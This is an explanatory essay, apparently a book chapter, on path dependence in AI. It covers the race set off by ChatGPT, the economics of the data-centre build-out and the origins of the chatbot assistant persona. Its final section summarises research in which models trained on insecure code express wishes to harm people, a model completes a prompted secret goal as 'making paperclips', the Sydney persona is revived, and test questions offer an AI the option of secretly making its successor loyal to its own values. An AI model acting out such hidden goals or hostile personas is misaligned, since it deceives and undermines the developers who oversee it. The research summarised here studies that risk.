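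Google was already changing its priorities. Managers declared a "code red", and an internal memo obtained by CNBC told the LaMDA team to put a response to ChatGPT ahead of other projects. On 6 February 2023, about eight weeks after the staff meeting, Google announced a chatbot named Bard (Fortune, 2023). The next day, Microsoft, which had agreed in January to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, presented a chatbot version of its Bing search engine. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "the race starts today".

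Google opened Bard to the public in March, reportedly after overruling an internal risk assessment (Tech.co, *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI*). OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month.

Some of these events are better evidence than others that one release caused the next. OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4 for early 2023 before ChatGPT came out, so its release in March is weak evidence of a response to ChatGPT. Bard is much stronger evidence, because the memo cites ChatGPT as the reason for the change and Google had just explained why it preferred to wait.

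### How a race feeds itself

The table shows why two companies may speed up even though both would rather not. Each can take time to test thoroughly, or speed up and release early. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B goes slowly | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A speeds up | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 4 by speeding up and 3 by going slowly too. If B speeds up, A gets 2 by speeding up too and 1 by going slowly. So whatever B does, A speeds up, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2, although both could have had 3 by going slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

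The table explains why restraint fails, but it contains no feedback loop. By its logic, both companies would have sped up at the first opportunity, without any provocation. Instead, Google held back a chatbot for about two years, until a rival succeeded.

The game fits this history better with one payoff changed. Suppose a company that speeds up alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, because a chatbot that invents facts damages its reputation. Waiting is now the best reply to a rival that waits (3 against 2.5), while speeding up is still the best reply to a rival that speeds up (2 against 1). Each company's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will speed up with probability p, A gets 3 − 2p on average by waiting and 2.5 − 0.5p by speeding up, so A waits only if p is below one third.

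This version has a feedback loop. Every release suggests that competitors are in a hurry, so it raises other companies' estimates of p and the loss they expect from waiting. Once a company's estimate passes one third, it brings its own release forward, which raises everyone else's estimate again. The loop can start before any company has released anything. OpenAI's executives acted on a fear that a rival was about to release a chatbot, and that fear would have had the same effect if it had been false.

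Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse the choice in much more detail in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, at any speed between 0 and 1, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

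In the simplest case, the risk has a constant rate λ whenever technology is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the danger is too small to hold anyone back, and the firms cannot sustain a pace that safety research can match.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, the danger is so great that a firm gains by slowing down even when its rival always races, so permanent racing by both is no longer stable.
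- Between the two thresholds, both racing and a safe pace are stable, in the sense that neither firm gains by departing from it alone.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The risk rises gradually and is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.9. If both firms race from a level start, each earns about 0.345 for every unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.4 if both keep to the speed of safety research. But a firm with a small lead earns only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so a race that has begun is a case of lock-in.

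The range in which the outcome can depend on history has width (1 − g)β in the constant-risk case. This range is wider when a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profits, as a successful chatbot threatened to do to Google's search business.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can develop an AI model for months before outsiders see it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In part of the middle range, firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay between development and release is short enough. In the theoretical model, firms care only about their own profits. If they also cared about harm to everyone else, they would find it easier to slow down.

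### Companies founded out of worry about AI

Many of the people in this race said they cared about such harm, and several had started their companies because of it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg considered advanced AI one of the greatest dangers of the century and wanted to help make it safe. Google bought the company in 2014. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, distrusted Google's control of the technology, and in 2015 he joined Altman and others in starting OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory.

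In 2018 OpenAI published a charter meant to prevent a race. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) quotes the charter's promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left over disagreements about its direction and founded Anthropic. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out their reasons. It argues that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers who avoid building such models can't study the problems that matter most. The essay also admits that research meant to make AI safer might speed up the deployment of dangerous systems.

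Critics believe this is what happened. The New York Times' *Ego, Fear and Money*, based on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, describes how each split produced another competitor and pushed them all to go faster. Anthropic's founders had also contributed to the race before they left OpenAI. By their own account they led the training of GPT-3, and some worked out the "scaling laws" that show how predictably a model improves with more data and computing power. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the AI laboratories were to blame for the race.

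The usual reply is that others would have built the technology anyway, and probably with less care. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, makes an extreme version of this argument. It infers from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and Mechanize takes the short gap as evidence that inventions appear almost as soon as the conditions are right.

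The two-year gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had spent years preparing to use the new computing power. OpenAI's speed can't show how long the world would have waited without OpenAI. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago quotes and attacks the Mechanize argument. He counts Google's decision to publish the transformer, the donations that founded OpenAI and the release of ChatGPT as free choices that sped up AI. He adds that experts now expect human-level AI much sooner than they did in 2020, but this doesn't show that those choices were the cause, since the earlier forecasts may simply have been wrong.

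The reply also depends on rivals' behaviour being fixed. Each founder could truthfully say that competitors would go ahead regardless, partly because those competitors were saying the same about them. Like the farmers with their pesticides, the founders were constrained individually but not collectively.

### Would a chatbot have taken off anyway?

Other companies had already built chatbots when OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT in November 2022, so the technology did not depend on that decision. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, that spring and was using it for safety research. According to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, two Google researchers had built a chatbot more than two years before the rush to respond to ChatGPT, but executives feared for the company's reputation and advertising income. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is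 a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the time that DeepMind had recently presented Sparrow, which had learned from human feedback, as ChatGPT had, and could also look up facts on the internet.

OpenAI's own plans are stronger evidence. If Schulman had voted to wait, the company would still have released chatbots with GPT-4 a few months later, and they would have been considerably better than ChatGPT. By the end of 2022, a widely used public chatbot was therefore almost certain to appear whichever way he voted, and the vote brought it forward by perhaps three to six months.

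Other companies' unreleased chatbots are weaker evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had never existed. Google had held back for years and might have continued to, because the risks to its reputation and advertising would have remained. Anthropic had decided against a public release, and said that it began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. ChatGPT helped to narrow that gap, which weakened Anthropic's reason for holding back. Without OpenAI, several companies might have kept capable chatbots to themselves for another year or two. But a startup or a Chinese company could have released one at any time, and OpenAI was right to think that somebody might.

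Nobody could have predicted the public reaction from the technology alone. Developers had used much the same model for months without much public excitement. ChatGPT added a simple chat window, was free and needed little skill, and each of these must have helped. But BlenderBot had also been a public chatbot, and its failure had led people inside OpenAI to expect ChatGPT to fail too. Whether the same launch would have gone as well a second time is unknown, because it happened only once, whereas Salganik and colleagues could track the same songs in several separate groups of listeners.

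A difference of a few months may still have mattered. It meant that the race began with a surprise, at a time when Google had decided against releasing a chatbot, and that Anthropic's restraint did nothing to ease OpenAI's fear of being overtaken. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, has studied such decisions as "costly signals", actions that show a company's intentions because it gives something up by taking them. Anthropic made a sacrifice by holding back Claude, but its explanation in *Core views* appeared in March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI had acted on that fear.

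### What competition has done to release dates and safety testing

Two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, nobody had tested it for security weaknesses, according to a researcher who spoke to The Verge. The team spent much of the remaining time on red teaming, or deliberately attacking the system to find its faults.

OpenAI took longer over GPT-4, spending six months on safety research and testing before the release, partly because it worried that a launch would set off a race and lower safety standards. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it also asked forecasters with good track records what would reduce that danger, and they said a further six-month delay and a quieter announcement would help. OpenAI released the model in March 2023 anyway. The report doesn't give the size of the expected benefit, and it calls the forecasting method experimental. It adds that quiet announcements may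 achieve little when a new ability is easy for anyone to use. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had introduced as a "low-key research preview", is an obvious example. Still, OpenAI chose not to use a means of slowing the race that its own forecasters expected to work, which counts against the claim that nobody could have steered events at that point.

Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher at OpenAI, left in 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In The New York Times' *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, nine current and former employees accused the company of putting growth first. People who leave after a dispute are not neutral, but their accusations are consistent with Google's reported handling of Bard's risk assessment.

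The clearest recent case is Anthropic. In *Core views* it had announced plans to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. In 2026 it rewrote the resulting pledge. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* attributes the change to competitive pressure and reports that the company would now rather keep up with its rivals than delay a risky model. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks that Anthropic's policy had always focused on distant catastrophes and neglected chatbots' everyday errors, so less was lost than it might seem.

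Anthropic also provides the best counterexample. On 7 April 2026 it published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and announced that it would not release the model to the general public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic judged a broad release irresponsible because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It gave selected technology companies access so that they could repair their systems first. A leading company can therefore still hold back a finished model when the danger is specific and immediate. But Anthropic expected less careful developers to reach the same level eventually, so the time available for repairs depended on how fast its competitors moved.

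## The data-centre build-out: how spending on computing feeds itself

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but data centres account for most of the growth. Companies are willing to spend this much partly because they have a formula for how much a model improves with more computing power.

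### What scaling laws predict

When a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%. Scaling laws describe how this loss falls as the model, its training data and the computing power grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the OpenAI paper that some of Anthropic's founders worked on, showed that the fall is regular enough to predict. The most widely used formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which DeepMind presented a model called Chinchilla:

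L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The loss never falls below E, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed computing budget a larger model has to train on less text.

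*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a large collection of web pages and got E ≈ 1.869, A ≈ 521, B ≈ 1,488 and α = β ≈ 0.353. The first row of the table shows the best use of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, the budget of an earlier DeepMind model called Gopher. The other rows use the same constants.

| Computing | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
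|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.156 | 2.025 |
| 10× | 220 billion | 4.3 trillion | 0.104 | 1.973 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.938 |
| 1,000× | 2.2 trillion | 43 trillion | 0.046 | 1.915 |

Measured by loss, scaling has diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in computing reliably removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor, so the gain shrinks each time (0.052, then 0.035, then 0.023) while the cost grows tenfold.

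The formula is also less reliable than the word "law" suggests. The 2020 paper advised spending extra computing mainly on larger models, with little more text. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that advice was wrong because it relied on the early stages of training runs. GPT-3 and Gopher had one or two training tokens per parameter, whereas the Chinchilla analysis recommends about 20. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that even the corrected formula predicts the loss of larger models poorly, and that its errors grow with the gap in computing between the runs used to fit it and the run being predicted. This makes it less accurate for a company planning a run ten times larger than its last one.

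Even a perfect forecast of the loss would be little help in predicting particular skills. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard calculation, and that a model's probability of getting it right rises from 1% to 90%. The model would be hugely better at arithmetic, but its average loss would fall by only 0.0045, less than a tenth of the drop from the first tenfold increase in the table. The formula also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out what a model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. And it doesn't include prices or customers, so a company can't use it to predict whether a lower loss will pay for itself.

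### How revenue turns into commitments

Spending on computing can bring in revenue that funds more computing. In a simplified example, an AI company spends 60% of each year's revenue on computing, and each dollar spent brings in two dollars of revenue the next year. Revenue and computing spending then both grow by 20% a year (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). If each dollar brings in only $1.50, both shrink by 10% a year. Outside investors can speed up the growth, and long contracts can keep spending high after revenue has started to fall.

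Anthropic's finances, which the company had to publish in 2026 before selling shares to the public, illustrate the loop. In the second quarter it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or a little over two dollars of revenue per dollar of computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). This ratio is an average, so it doesn't show how much revenue the next dollar spent on computing will bring in. In the third quarter, revenue reached $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier.

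That quarter also shows why a growing company signs long contracts, even though they oblige it to keep paying. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), the company mainly blamed computing it had bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing under its multi-year deals. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made a profit.

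By early November Anthropic had promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. An amended filing eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, with payments running until 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's obligations, before paying any staff. The obligations average about $106 billion a year to the end of 2030, so revenue would have to rise by more than half to match them.

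Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter alone, so the company can meet its commitments even if revenue grows much more slowly from now on. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But it cannot meet those commitments for long without growth, as it acknowledges in the filing: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend. In June it had about $10.8 billion of such contracted revenue still to come, which is small compared with its own commitments.

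The commitments also tie in the companies that supply the computing. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). By the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. The owners of the buildings and equipment can borrow on the strength of those leases (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*), so their debts come to depend on Anthropic's forecast of its own growth. If Anthropic stopped growing, it would still owe the money, and its rivals would try to take its customers.

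### Moore's law as a timetable

In the chip industry, a forecast has influenced spending for decades. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Chipmakers came to treat his forecast, known as Moore's law, as a timetable. From the 1990s an industry roadmap set out what each future generation of chips would require, so that the makers of lenses, chemicals and machinery could have their products ready on time. Each firm invested because it expected the others to keep to the schedule, and their investment helped make the forecast come true.

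Scaling laws relate loss to computing, but they don't predict when a given loss will be reached. Belief in them affects how much computing companies buy and how soon, but not how far the loss falls for a given amount of computing. The build-out could go exactly to plan and still disappoint its investors if customers turn out not to value the improvement.

In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) sees a stronger kind of path dependence, in which scaling is a habit of search. He says companies look for progress in larger models because they found it there before, and the data centres they build for one model make the next one easier to attempt. He argues that this creates increasing returns and that the concentration of AI in a few firms follows from the technology itself. Few companies could sign contracts like Anthropic's, which supports his argument. But because the scaling laws show diminishing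 returns, the increasing returns have to come from business, for instance from spreading the cost of training a model over more customers, and competition can take that advantage away.

### Why the same ability keeps getting cheaper

Companies that pay to reach a new level of ability don't keep it to themselves for long. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

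Prices fall fastest at first, by 66% a quarter, and the rate slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition removes that premium. They warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for. One reader objected that investors' money may be subsidising the prices. A steady subsidy would make AI look cheaper throughout, but it would not make prices fall 13-fold every year.

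Falling prices can reduce an AI company's returns on old investments while strengthening the case for new ones. A model that was expensive to develop loses much of its earning power within a year, so the company has to develop another. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but extra use added far more than that.

Falling prices can also increase total spending. In the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* predicts the same for AI. But when the price of a task falls 13-fold, spending on it rises only if people buy more than 13 times as much. Total spending on AI has clearly risen so far, though partly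 because customers keep moving to better models and not only because they use the old ones more.

### Is this ordinary investment?

The build-out might simply be an industry expanding to serve its customers. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft announced strong growth in cloud computing in October 2026 as demand for AI surged. Microsoft lowered its spending plan for the year by $5 billion, though this was because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The high price of short-term computing also suggests a shortage. And Anthropic doesn't seem to be relying on investors' money to operate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of the year and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion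 it had raised.

However, some of this evidence counts the same money twice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, rent computing to it and buy its models. When Anthropic pays Google for computing, Google reports growing demand for its cloud, but some of that money may have come from Google. The best evidence of independent demand is what other businesses pay for AI, which at Anthropic is already billions of dollars a quarter.

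By Kahn's account, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. Most of the money was therefore a bet on demand for models that don't exist yet. If investment only followed demand, most of it would have gone to serving existing customers. This is not unusual in itself, since railways and power companies have also built ahead of demand. Customers' demand is real and started the growth, but the size of the build-out depends on expectations that present revenue can't justify.

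### Who carries the debt

In December 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected outside investors to finance about half, mostly through debt. A year later it estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bond borrowing by companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)).

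Companies also have obligations that are less visible than bonds, such as leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. Including these, the Bank of England put the total exposure of six companies at just over $4 trillion, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). That figure is the amount they might have to pay, not the amount they might lose. The Bank is concerned that so many firms now depend on one another's promises. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one place has become more likely to spread.

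The same report describes a force that works against the loop. AI investment adds to the demand for capital, and may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. Higher rates make new data centres more expensive to finance, which should eventually slow construction even if investors stay confident.

### What a fall in investment would and would not reverse

Chips are the easiest part of the build-out to undo, because newer ones soon make them uneconomic and leases on them run for about five years. If companies stopped replacing their chips, much of today's computing capacity would be obsolete by the early 2030s. Puffert would count this short-lived influence as the most trivial form of path dependence.

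Buildings and power supplies last far longer than chips. Some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a McKinsey projection that data centres' demand for power will grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030, with AI taking about 70% of the capacity. A company with a building, a grid connection and 15 years of power left to pay for has good reason to install new chips when the old ones age. But a data centre can hold many kinds of chip, and a power station can serve other customers, so the large supply of computing and electricity that persists ties the world less tightly to any particular kind of AI.

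The debt used to buy chips lasts longer than the chips do. In a slump, borrowers would still owe money on equipment that no longer covered its costs, and if they went bankrupt, the losses would pass to their lenders.

Political support is harder to measure. The Bank of England says that AI investment has supported global growth, so a government that restricted it would hurt the economy immediately, while the benefit might come years later. Schön and colleagues recommend requiring environmental assessments for any major expansion of infrastructure. Governments would find such a rule easier to introduce before building starts, when fewer jobs and loans depend on it.

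A fall in investment would slow the development of the most capable models, because each further gain from scaling needs many times more computing. It would also stop planned projects that have not yet been started. Since Anthropic pays its cloud suppliers only for capacity they deliver, unfinished data centres would be abandoned first, and suppliers that had borrowed to build them would suffer most.

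A slump in AI spending would leave existing models available. Companies could keep running them on the chips they have, and nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. Engineers would still know how to get more out of each chip, so the price of a given ability would probably keep falling, though more slowly without new hardware. New owners would buy buildings and equipment at lower prices. When the telecommunications boom ended in the early 2000s, several of the companies that had laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, but the cable stayed in the ground and later carried cheap internet traffic. A slump in AI could likewise make today's abilities cheaper and more common while delaying the next generation of models.

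## The assistant character: how writing about AI shapes later AI

Most chatbots have a similar character. They are polite, knowledgeable, eager to help and quick to admit that they might be wrong. Researchers at Anthropic wrote an early version of this character in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, because they wanted something to test safety methods on. Language models have since produced enormous amounts of text in that character's voice. People publish some of it online, along with their own views on how AI behaves, and companies train later models on both. What people write about AI, including warnings that it will turn against them, may therefore affect how later AI behaves.

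### Fourteen invented conversations

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, but it may also write five more questions, as if completing an exam paper. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, worked around this tendency with a prompt of about 4,600 words containing fourteen invented conversations between a person and an AI assistant. They put each new question at the end of the prompt, where the most likely continuation was an answer in the same style.

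The GitHub user jareddk posted the text as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. Its opening lines describe the assistant as helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware and "humble-but-knowledgeable". In the conversations, the assistant explains the summary of a physics paper, redrafts an essay and helps someone decide what to say about a friend's parenting. When a user asks about a 1996 election in Bangladesh, it first recommends Google or Wikipedia because its memory is hazy, then gives an answer and asks the user to check it.

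Two of the researchers wrote these conversations ad hoc. The team also trained a model to give similar answers without the prompt, which made the character part of the model. Anthropic then refined it with human feedback, as *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes. People chose the better of two answers, and training made the preferred kind more likely. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, an introduction to some early essays on base models, explains that the prompt still mattered because rewards can only improve an assistant that the model already produces. Developers therefore first have to get the base model to play one.

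OpenAI was taking a similar approach. In early 2022 it trained GPT-3 to follow instructions by using people's judgements of its answers, and it borrowed Askell and colleagues' three aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. ChatGPT came out of this work later that year, and its success gave other companies an example to follow.

Some kind of polite helper would probably have appeared anyway, since companies want to sell a useful product and avoid scandals. The details are more contingent, and a different pair of researchers might have written a character that was blunter or never talked about itself.

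### How a model fills in a character

In the essay *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that the assistant began as a largely blank character. The 2021 prompt gave it manners and a few virtues, but no history and hardly any wishes of its own. No such assistant existed at the time, so a base model had to predict what one would be like from science fiction and speculation about AI. Later models could also draw on ChatGPT's answers and on what people wrote about them. Nostalgebraist's main worry is that much of this writing describes AI turning against humanity. AI safety researchers add to it when they publish their fears and the results of tests in which they trick models into misbehaving.

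In comments on the essay, Richard Ngo wrote that people develop in a similar way. A child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, and work out the details later. Chris Leong pointed out that companies now describe the characters they want in much more detail. Anthropic, for example, has written a long constitution for Claude.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, named the general idea and collected the evidence for it. It argues that a language model learns in pretraining to produce many characters, or personas, from real people to fictional robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this theory, each training example changes the model's estimate of what sort of character the assistant is.

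The theory explains some strange results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious than someone who doesn't, so the training made a malicious character more probable. The same training did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, because the model was then just following instructions. A study of GPT-4o found a pattern of internal activity that controlled such changes. The pattern was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

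Another test gives a more direct hint that models borrow from stories about AI. Researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a few words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". An AI that fills the world with paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training would have produced that goal. However, the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the answer shows where the model drew the detail from but doesn't show that it had such a goal.

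Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. It would be incomplete if, for example, the model pursued goals that didn't belong to any character. This matters for safety because giving the assistant a good character would not remove such goals.

### Sydney

Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is the best-known case of a character persisting after the product that produced it had changed. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, describe the persona as an accident caused by long, strange instructions, and probably also by imperfect training and a poor method of choosing words. Within a few weeks, Microsoft changed Bing so that users could no longer call up the persona. By then, its conversations had spread through social networks, blogs and newspapers, from which they entered the training data of later models.

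Milička and Bednářová collected 4,536 fables about pairs of animals, many of them metaphors for relations between humans and AI, from 12 models made by five companies. Each model wrote first as itself, then with the original Bing instructions, and finally with only the three words "You are Sydney". Given those three words, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released more than two years after Sydney disappeared, produced strings of short parallel sentences like those the original Sydney was known for. The Bing instructions worked less well. With them, Claude 3 Opus refused to write 59 of 126 fables, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote that it was Claude before telling its fable anyway.

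This supports the claim that a model can learn a character from published text and play it on request. It is much weaker evidence that Sydney affects how models behave when nobody mentions the name. Milička and Bednářová built the collection for other researchers to analyse and didn't measure how closely each model resembles the original. They also couldn't compare two models that differed only in whether their training data included text about Sydney.

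### A controlled test

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) made that kind of comparison for writing about AI in general, using four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included longer and better documents. One model was trained on the ordinary text. For another, the researchers replaced documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which together made up about 9% of the web text. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's artificial documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described AI systems behaving well in the same situations.

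The test had 4,174 two-choice questions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Tice and colleagues call choices like the second misaligned because they go against what the developers intend. They had written about 2,800 documents of each type for each of 2,671 questions, which they based on articles about AI. They wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, so those questions show whether the effect carries over to new situations.

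The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column covers the article questions, asked after post-training with an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about bad conduct added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
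| Documents about good conduct added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The bad examples did little before post-training. Random answers would score 50%, so the 51% doesn't indicate an overall preference for bad conduct. In further runs, the share rose to 67% when the model read the bad examples only in the last 9% of training, and to 73.5% when it read them only in the last 1%. These results are clearly worse than chance, so they are better evidence that stories of hostile AI can make a model less safe.

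The results after post-training complicate this. All four models went through the same post-training, on about two million example conversations and then some 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the model whose earlier training had included text about bad conduct throughout made misaligned choices 21% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that learns early to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But the models given the bad examples late did worse than the ordinary model, at 42 to 43%. Timing may explain the difference, although these models also saw only about a tenth as many such documents. Each version was trained only once, so the reversal could be partly luck.

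The good examples still helped after post-training, but the benefit looks less impressive next to the other models in the comparison. Olmo 2, an ordinary open-weight model of similar size, was not trained on any of these documents, yet only 8% of its choices were misaligned under the same instruction. It differs in too many ways for a fair comparison, but its score suggests that a developer might get the same benefit from better conventional training.

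In the test, a model only has to choose the better of two printed answers. That is much easier than behaving well through hours of work with real tools, which models of this size can't do. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that they did not try the more intensive post-training methods that leading companies use.

### Does later training drown out what a model has read?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of *the void* but doubted that discussing AI risk does much harm. In a comment on the essay, he imagined a model that could become either a good character or a bad one. He thought alarming text might shift the odds between them by "a couple bits or so", and post-training would shift them by vastly more.

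Invented numbers can illustrate this argument. Suppose the two characters would otherwise be equally likely, but alarming text makes the bad one four times as likely as the good one. Post-training then supplies 20 bits in favour of the good character. Each bit doubles the odds, so together they multiply them by 2²⁰, or about a million. The good character ends up favoured by about 260,000 to 1, which in practice differs negligibly from the odds of about a million to 1 without the alarming text.

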